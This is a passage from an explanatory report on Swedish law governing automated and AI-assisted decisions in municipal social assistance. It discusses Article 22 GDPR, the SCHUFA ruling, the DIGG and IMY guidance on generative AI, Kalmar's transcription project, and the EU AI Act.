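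Lund University's law faculty pointed out that others had questioned this assessment. The Centre for Justice, a Swedish public-interest law firm, proposed adding to the law that public bodies must tell people when a decision is automated and must always reconsider it if the person asks. The government replied that the existing rules on correcting and changing decisions were enough.

The Centre for Justice has the better argument, at least on reconsideration. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must change a decision only if it finds the decision obviously wrong in some essential respect and can change it quickly, simply and without harm to any party. That duty doesn't give people the right to have a person look at their case. Swedish law already gives drivers a right to reconsideration of automated decisions on congestion tax. A similar rule for municipalities would take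 some staff time, but few people should need to use it if the software is as reliable as its supporters believe.

The gap in notice is smaller, because the GDPR itself requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22. But if the government's first answer were right, a rule-based robot would fall outside that duty too. People may not be able to tell from the decision letter that a decision was automated, since Dalman notes that an automated decision doesn't have to name a decision-maker.

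Akademikerförbundet SSR wanted parliament to regulate when artificial intelligence is unsuitable, with a "black list" of situations in which decisions must be explainable. The government preferred to leave the boundary to those who apply the law, as in the state agencies, and noted that parliament could still restrict automation in particular fields. A list would go out of date, which supports the government's position. But if the boundary is left to practice, it becomes clear only when someone appeals, and people who have little money and urgently need next month's rent are not the most likely to appeal.

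### When decision support counts as a decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice gave its first major interpretation of Article 22, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the person would have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would say it had made no decision.

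The ruling matters for the many municipalities whose robots prepare a proposal for a caseworker to approve. The parallel isn't exact, since a municipality both runs the software and makes the decision, and the case involved profiling. But both situations raise the worry that a human step at the end may add nothing. Vinge and Fjaestad argue that an individual employee often finds it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reject the system's proposal, so the distinction between supporting a decision and making one loses its meaning.

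What caseworkers do before agreeing with the software would be a better test of whether they take an active part in the decision than how often they agree. Even active caseworkers would nearly always agree with a program that was nearly always right. The caseworkers in Svensson's interviews who kept asking for receipts and bank statements were taking an active part. A caseworker who approves forty proposals in ten minutes probably isn't, however the decisions are classified under the delegation rules.

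For social assistance, the practical difference may be modest, because the same procedural safeguards apply whether a person or a machine decides. The difference is greater in cases open only to legality review, where the government has accepted that the safeguards fall short of the GDPR. In such cases, a municipality that lets staff approve the software's proposals without properly reviewing them could therefore breach Article 22, even if it has not delegated any decisions to a machine.

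The court also said that suitable safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. An appeal to a Swedish court involves a human, but not one from the municipality, so the government's 2022 position is now harder to defend.

### A monthly application under these rules

Decisions on social assistance are open to administrative appeal, so none of the four exclusions applies, but it is still an open question whether the software can meet the other legal requirements. As a rule of thumb, the government says automation can suit decisions that have clear rules for granting an application and rely entirely on what the applicant has reported. It did not rule out using other information that the applicant has agreed to add.

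The Administrative Procedure Act requires clear reasons for decisions that have more than an insignificant effect on someone, unless reasons are obviously unnecessary. When a person gets everything she asked for, as with the tenant's April application in the earlier example, the calculation should be enough explanation.

Suppose the tax records show wages of 5,000 kronor instead of the 3,400 she reported. The software could subtract the higher figure and approve 6,000, but because this is a partial refusal, the municipality would first have to show her the conflicting record and let her comment. Her employer may have made a mistake, or the sum may include wages she had already declared in March. Someone has to read her reply, decide whether the duty to investigate requires more, and give reasons that fit her case, which a standard sentence about excess income is unlikely to do.

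The law does not forbid automated refusals outright. State agencies usually send likely refusals to an official, but the Transport Agency's software can revoke a commercial transport permit when the holder has no registered vehicle. Whether someone has a registered vehicle is much easier to establish than what a household can live on. Even under the present law, Trelleborg's automated rejections would be the hardest part of its practice to defend.

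Requests outside the national standard are even harder to automate, because whether a new bed or a costly dental treatment is reasonable depends on the person's situation. A committee could set fixed limits and program them, but the software would then apply those limits where the law calls for an individual assessment.

For families with children, the inquiry also thought that a child's right to express an opinion would be difficult to respect unless a person made the decision. It noted that the law required caseworkers to have special qualifications for some tasks concerning children. The inquiry cited the Social Services Act of 2001, which the new Act replaced in July 2025, so its chapter numbers are out of date. The child's right to be heard doesn't depend on the old Act, because it is also in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has been Swedish law since 2020. Software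 may still be able to renew an unchanged payment to a parent, but the right matters more when the family could lose its home after a refusal, or when the application concerns something for the child.

A municipality also can't solve its data problems by requiring everyone to use the online form. The government stressed that automation is no reason to make demands of people that the law doesn't support. Someone who applies on paper will often need a caseworker, and the committee has to keep one available.

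### What the reform left out

JO supported the reform but wanted more openness, including access to source code and algorithms. So did several other bodies, including the union, Uppsala University's mathematics department and a research centre for municipal studies at Linköping University. The government acknowledged that people might find it unclear which information lay behind a decision, but it declined to add rules on documentation or access because it thought these questions concerned automated decisions in the whole public sector and did not belong in a bill about municipalities. It referred to earlier proposals still under preparation, a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI and the coming EU AI Act.

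The argument is reasonable as a point about drafting, since it would be odd to have a right to see a municipality's code but not the Tax Agency's. It is weaker on timing, because municipalities got the power to automate in 2022, while the matching openness depended on later legislation that the government did not promise.

In *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125 Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, a motion with five party colleagues, the Moderate politician Karin Enström welcomed automation but wanted the full municipal council to approve any delegation to software, the source code to be public, and people to be told when a decision is automated. Committees already needed the council's approval to use remote participation, and the motion proposed the same rule for automation. Members of the inquiry's parliamentary reference group had also disagreed on this point.

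*Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, a report by parliament's Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet), rejected the motion in May 2022 and backed the government on every point. Enström chaired the meeting and signed the report, but recorded her dissent with three other Moderates. The majority argued mainly that a uniform system of delegation is easier to apply, and that the council can still influence committees through guidelines and budgets. But the inquiry conceded that the council cannot forbid a committee to automate. A council vote would have given residents a public debate before the software was put into use, which Gothenburg's parents never had. The parents still wouldn't have learned how the software measured distance, so of the three proposals, publishing the code would have helped them most.

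Another motion, published by Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, calls for an inquiry into whether courts could review the legality of decision systems as well as individual decisions. Like Kronblad, its author objects to the burden of proof that people now face. A resident can probably already ask a court to review the legality of a committee's decision to delegate to software. But the time limit is three weeks, while a faulty rule in the program could surface years later, and the court would mainly see a line in a list of delegated powers.

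The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling has since strengthened people's right to an explanation of decisions made about them, but not the public's access to the systems.

Johan Hirschfeldt, a former president of the Svea Court of Appeal, wrote the chapter "Algorithms and social benefit systems should follow constitutional law" in the book by Vinge and Fjaestad. The chapter discusses the questions that a high-profile algorithm scandal raises for countries committed to fundamental legal principles. Sweden's constitution requires public power to be exercised under the law, and public bodies to be objective and treat people equally. If these duties extend to the program itself, a committee would need more than a valid delegation to meet them. It would also have to know which rules the software applies and be able to show that they match the statute.

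## What DIGG and IMY tell public bodies about generative AI

A committee that uses software like Trelleborg's can print out the rules and, with some effort, compare them with the statute. It can't do that with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody has written rules for the model to follow. If an applicant asks why a chatbot wrote that her old bed was still usable, nobody can point to the rule that produced the sentence. The model learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and builds an answer by choosing one likely piece of text after another. Most systems leave some of this choice to chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Some answers contain false statements that look exactly like true ones.

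Generative AI produces text or other content in response to instructions. Public bodies are interested in it because it can do work that fixed rules can't. Trelleborg's robot needed an online form with a number in every box, whereas a language model can summarise a letter that an applicant has written in their own words, or turn a caseworker's notes into readable Swedish.

### The guidelines of January 2025

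On 4 July 2024 the government asked DIGG, the Agency for Digital Government, and IMY, the privacy authority, to write guidance on generative AI for the whole public sector except education and research. DIGG would coordinate the work, and IMY would decide the part on data protection. The decision, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten att ta fram riktlinjer* (Regeringen, 2024), mentions fairly modest tasks, such as answering common questions from the public and summarising large amounts of information for internal analysis. The government also hoped for new, more personalised services. The guidance was meant to help managers judge whether to use the technology at all, but the government's stated aim was to promote its use.

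DIGG and IMY published their guidelines in January 2025. According to *Guidelines for generative AI for government agencies*, by the copyright organisation Rättighetsalliansen, the 18 guidelines cover seven areas: management and responsibility, information security, copyright, data protection, ethics, labour law and procurement.

DIGG repeatedly advises every public body to have its own AI policy. IMY adds that managers should approve each use in advance and tell employees what they may use the system for and what information they may enter. For automated decisions about individuals, IMY requires a public body to make sure that bias and invented facts don't harm anyone. A public body that can't do this should choose another solution, such as a rule-based system. This advice is surprising in guidance written to promote generative AI, but it seems right for the monthly calculation of social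 assistance, where Trelleborg's older technology is the better tool.

The guidelines are not binding. *Guidelines for Generative AI in Public Administration*, an entry in the AI policy database of Uniandes, a Colombian university, lists them as voluntary. A municipality can ignore DIGG's advice on having a policy without breaking the law, but it may well break the law if it ignores the data protection part, which explains the GDPR. The GDPR is binding, and IMY enforces it.

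DIGG called the guidelines a first version in *Riktlinjer för användning av generativ AI och kompetenshöjande insatser* (2025). It planned to revise them during 2025 and then evaluate whether to continue. In July 2025, IMY still expected continuous updates (*National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched*, 2025). Uniandes records three updates and cites a DIGG text from October 2025.

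DIGG closes on 31 December 2026. The government told it to prepare for this in *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning att förbereda en överföring av uppgifter* (2025). Its tasks will merge with those of the Post and Telecom Authority in a new agency, Digitaliseringsmyndigheten, which starts work on 1 January 2027 under *Förordning med instruktion för Digitaliseringsmyndigheten* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). Section 19 makes guidance on AI a permanent duty, whereas the 2025 guidelines began as a one-off assignment. It does not give the agency power to issue binding rules on how public bodies use AI. IMY may also change its name, under a proposal the government circulated in June 2026, *Remiss av promemorian Dataskyddsmyndigheten*.

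### Drafting a decision with a chatbot

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example applies for 3,000 kronor for a new bed, saying hers has broken and enclosing a doctor's note about her back. Her caseworker wants a chatbot to draft the decision. *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (IMY, 2025) explains what the municipality has to settle first.

A public body needs a purpose for processing personal data with a chatbot. "Using AI" doesn't count, because AI is only a means, but "drafting reasons for decisions on extra costs" would probably be acceptable. The purpose also limits what the caseworker may type in, since the chatbot can draft reasons without the tenant's name or personal identity number.

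The municipality then needs a legal basis. Public bodies normally rely on having a task in the public interest, and deciding on social assistance is one. The use of personal data must also be necessary, and IMY generously accepts that it can be if it makes the work more efficient. But IMY demands clearer legal support as the risks grow, and health information such as the doctor's note needs specific support. IMY's earlier project with Lidingö municipality, on using AI to answer requests for official documents, shows how much the risk matters. IMY thought that a narrow tool for masking sensitive details was probably lawful, while a broader service probably was not, although the legal support was largely the same.

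The municipality remains responsible for the data, normally even when the system behaves unexpectedly. The supplier only processes data on the municipality's behalf, unless it uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its model. A free chatbot in a browser is therefore a poor choice, because a municipality can rarely set terms for such a service.

Accuracy is harder to ensure. A draft might state that the tenant "has a functioning bed" and that local guidelines allow a new one every ten years. Neither statement is in the file, but both sound like something a caseworker would write. IMY expects a person to check the text. It notes that connecting the system to selected documents (retrieval-augmented generation) reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. It also suggests that models which show their reasoning step by step are easier to check. That probably helps less than IMY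 hopes, because the model generates those steps in the same way as the answer, and they may not reflect how it got there. The caseworker still has to compare the draft with the tenant's letter, which takes up some of the time the chatbot saved.

Before using the chatbot routinely, the municipality probably needs a data protection impact assessment, which identifies the risks and the measures to address them. The GDPR requires one when the risks to people are likely to be high. IMY mentions new technology, large-scale processing, sensitive data and automated decisions as signs of high risk, and the bed application involves at least two of them.

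Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether the caseworker or the chatbot reaches the conclusion. If the caseworker has read the application, decided to approve it and noted why, the chatbot only helps with the writing. If she asks the chatbot whether to approve it and signs its answer, the decision may count as automated, because IMY follows the *SCHUFA* ruling and looks at whether the person relies decisively on the system's output. The difference is hard to see afterwards, because a fluent draft may give better-written reasons than before, even though no official ever had them. Caseworkers could guard against this by recording the outcome and their main reason before they open the chatbot.

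The tenant may not be able to find out what the caseworker typed either, so they would see the finished decision but might not know that a leading question produced it. IMY thinks a prompt can count as unfinished text or a personal note, which the GDPR's right of access doesn't cover unless someone has passed it to a third party. A supplier that processes data for the municipality doesn't count as a third party.

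### Transcription in Kalmar

Kalmar, a municipality of about 73,000 people, wants to use generative AI at an earlier stage, when social workers document their conversations. The aims are to reduce administration and free up time for clients, according to *Projektplan, AI tal till text* (Dzananovic, 2026). IMY examined the plan in its innovation sandbox, a series of workshops in which it advises on a project without granting exemptions from the law. It published its conclusions in *Transkribering inom socialtjänsten* (2026).

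The service would record a conversation between a social worker and, for example, a parent. Speech recognition software would transcribe the recording, and a language model would summarise the transcript using questions from the national framework for child welfare cases. The social worker would correct the summary before adding relevant parts to the investigation.

IMY assessed whether Kalmar municipality's planned service could comply with the GDPR. It did not assess how well the service worked. Kalmar had not put the service into operation, and IMY gives no error rates or measurements of time saved. IMY had no reason to doubt the municipality's expectation that the service would save time and catch details staff might miss. The assessment did not cover secrecy law, the rules on official documents or the EU AI Act.

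IMY concluded that there could be a legal basis, mainly because the law already requires social workers to document these conversations. It also found that Article 22 did not apply, because the summary would contain no conclusions or recommendations and the social worker would base the decision on other documents as well. This reading of Article 22 seems right, but a summary can still influence a decision by what it leaves out. If a mother says that her partner "lost his temper, but not with the children", and the summary keeps only the first half, the social worker starts with a different picture of the family.

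IMY therefore relied more on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Here that means correctly recording what someone said, whether or not it was true. If a child says that an adult hit her, the record is accurate if she said it. Social workers should check the summary before it enters the case file, ideally while they still remember the conversation. Kalmar aims to do this within 72 hours and will keep the recording and transcript for that long. IMY also wants the municipality to train staff, give them scheduled time for checking and somewhere to report errors, and set rules for encryption, access and deletion. Kalmar intends to tell people about the service beforehand and, where appropriate, read the summary aloud so that they can comment. The GDPR doesn't require reading the summary aloud, but this may be the best of these checks because the person who said the words is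 present.

IMY describes how human review can fail. It cites studies in which radiologists, regardless of experience, relied too heavily on AI suggestions when reading mammograms. At the Polish employment service, staff who were meant to review an algorithm's sorting of jobseekers lacked time and training, and in several cases managers forbade them to depart from it. In Kalmar, IMY and the municipality expect social workers to check the service's summaries critically at first, but less carefully if it performs well. New employees with little experience of writing such summaries themselves may also accept the output too readily. IMY wants the municipality to remain able to do the work manually in case the technology fails.

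Deleting the recording is a difficult trade-off, because a parent who disputes the summary three months later can't compare it with what she said. She can't do that with today's handwritten notes either, but the recording is better evidence. Since the service already holds it briefly, the municipality has a reason to consider keeping it when someone objects.

### The guidance in use

Mats Snäll of DIGG has said that the guidance shows how to think, not what to do. Each public body therefore has to work out much of the practical content itself. DIGG expected the guidelines to help mainly bodies that had barely started with AI, and thought more advanced organisations might find them insufficient.

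Municipal policies differ in how much they add. Söderköpings kommun (2025) makes employees responsible for what they enter and how they use the results, and requires committees to do an analysis first. Töreboda kommun's *Riktlinje för användning av AI* specifies which AI services people may use in the municipality and its companies, which is easier to follow and to check. Sundsvall, which had automated school travel decisions, goes further in *Regler & riktlinjer*. It gives employees a checklist and a self-test on what they may enter into public chatbots, and has a four-level process for judging whether a use may be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Söderköping's approach leaves much of the responsibility with individual employees, who may not know that a chatbot's supplier keeps the text. With a list of approved services, someone better placed to assess such risks makes the decision.

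Gullspångs kommun's *Riktlinje för användning av AI* opens almost word for word like Töreboda's. Sharing a text is sensible for two small neighbouring municipalities, but having a policy doesn't necessarily mean that each has thought through its own risks. It also doesn't show that DIGG's guidance led to the policy.

There is some evidence that municipalities use the guidance. Österåker considered both agencies' advice in *Utvärdering av pilot med AI-baserad transkribering* and concluded that AI transcription could be useful if introduced gradually with clear routines. Kalmar has written a data protection impact assessment for its child and family services, *Konsekvensbedömning enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

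Evidence of effects is much weaker. DIGG could not report any effects at the launch because the guidelines had only just appeared. Socialstyrelsen reported in 2026 that AI had so far had a limited influence on how municipalities organised their work. Municipalities saw positive effects but found it hard to judge the benefit to the people they serve. None of this shows whether employees follow the policies or whether decisions have become more accurate. A municipality could start to find out by comparing a sample of AI-drafted decisions with the case files and counting the facts that appear only in the draft.

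### Guidance or binding rules

The case for flexible guidance is that the technology changes quickly and public bodies use it for very different things. DIGG considered it impossible to write complete, lasting guidelines in half a year. If parliament wrote IMY's technical advice into law, some of it could soon be obsolete, such as the advice on settings that make a model's output more predictable. The GDPR and the Administrative Procedure Act already apply whatever technology a municipality uses.

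The argument for binding rules is that voluntary measures have the least effect where people most need them. *Redovisning av myndighetens arbete med artificiell intelligens* (2025) lists DIGG's trust model (*Förtroendemodellen*), a tool for documenting AI systems, among the agency's efforts to promote AI. The organisations most likely to complete it are those already willing to be open. Gothenburg's school authority, which didn't tell parents that it used an algorithm, would hardly have completed it voluntarily. Swedish researchers were already discussing the move from ethical guidelines to legislation in 2022, when Larsson and Ledendal's *AI i offentlig sektor* described transparency as a central issue for public bodies that use AI.

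DIGG's work on accessible websites gives some idea of what binding rules can do. The law requires public websites and apps to work for people with disabilities, and DIGG checks them. *Årsredovisning 2025* reports that most organisations fixed the faults DIGG found in its in-depth reviews and that websites it rechecked had improved. But DIGG completed only 17 of the 25 in-depth website reviews that EU rules require, and rated its own supervision as insufficient. Checking a language model's effect on thousands of decisions would be harder than checking a website, so new rules without more staff might achieve little.

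The technical advice could reasonably stay flexible while a few duties become binding, such as telling people when AI has helped prepare a decision and keeping enough records for someone to check the decision. These duties would not become outdated when new models are released.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act makes some such duties binding. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. A municipality using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell people that it uses the system. Someone seriously affected by a decision also has a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

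Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends more on its purpose than on the product. Using a general chatbot to polish a letter does not make it high-risk. If a municipality starts using the same chatbot to assess who should get social assistance, the municipality may take on the much heavier duties of a provider, including technical documentation and risk management. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the outcome. Kalmar's transcription might qualify as currently planned, but a later version that recommended measures would be hard to justify under this exemption.

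These duties do not yet apply. As The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to benefit decisions and the second to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

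Systems that only carry out rules written by people may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Trelleborg's robot probably falls outside, and so does Gothenburg's school algorithm if Kronblad is right that it contained no AI. The exclusion makes some sense because written rules are easier to inspect than a language model, but even a simple rule can do serious harm if the people it affects never get to read it, as happened in Gothenburg.
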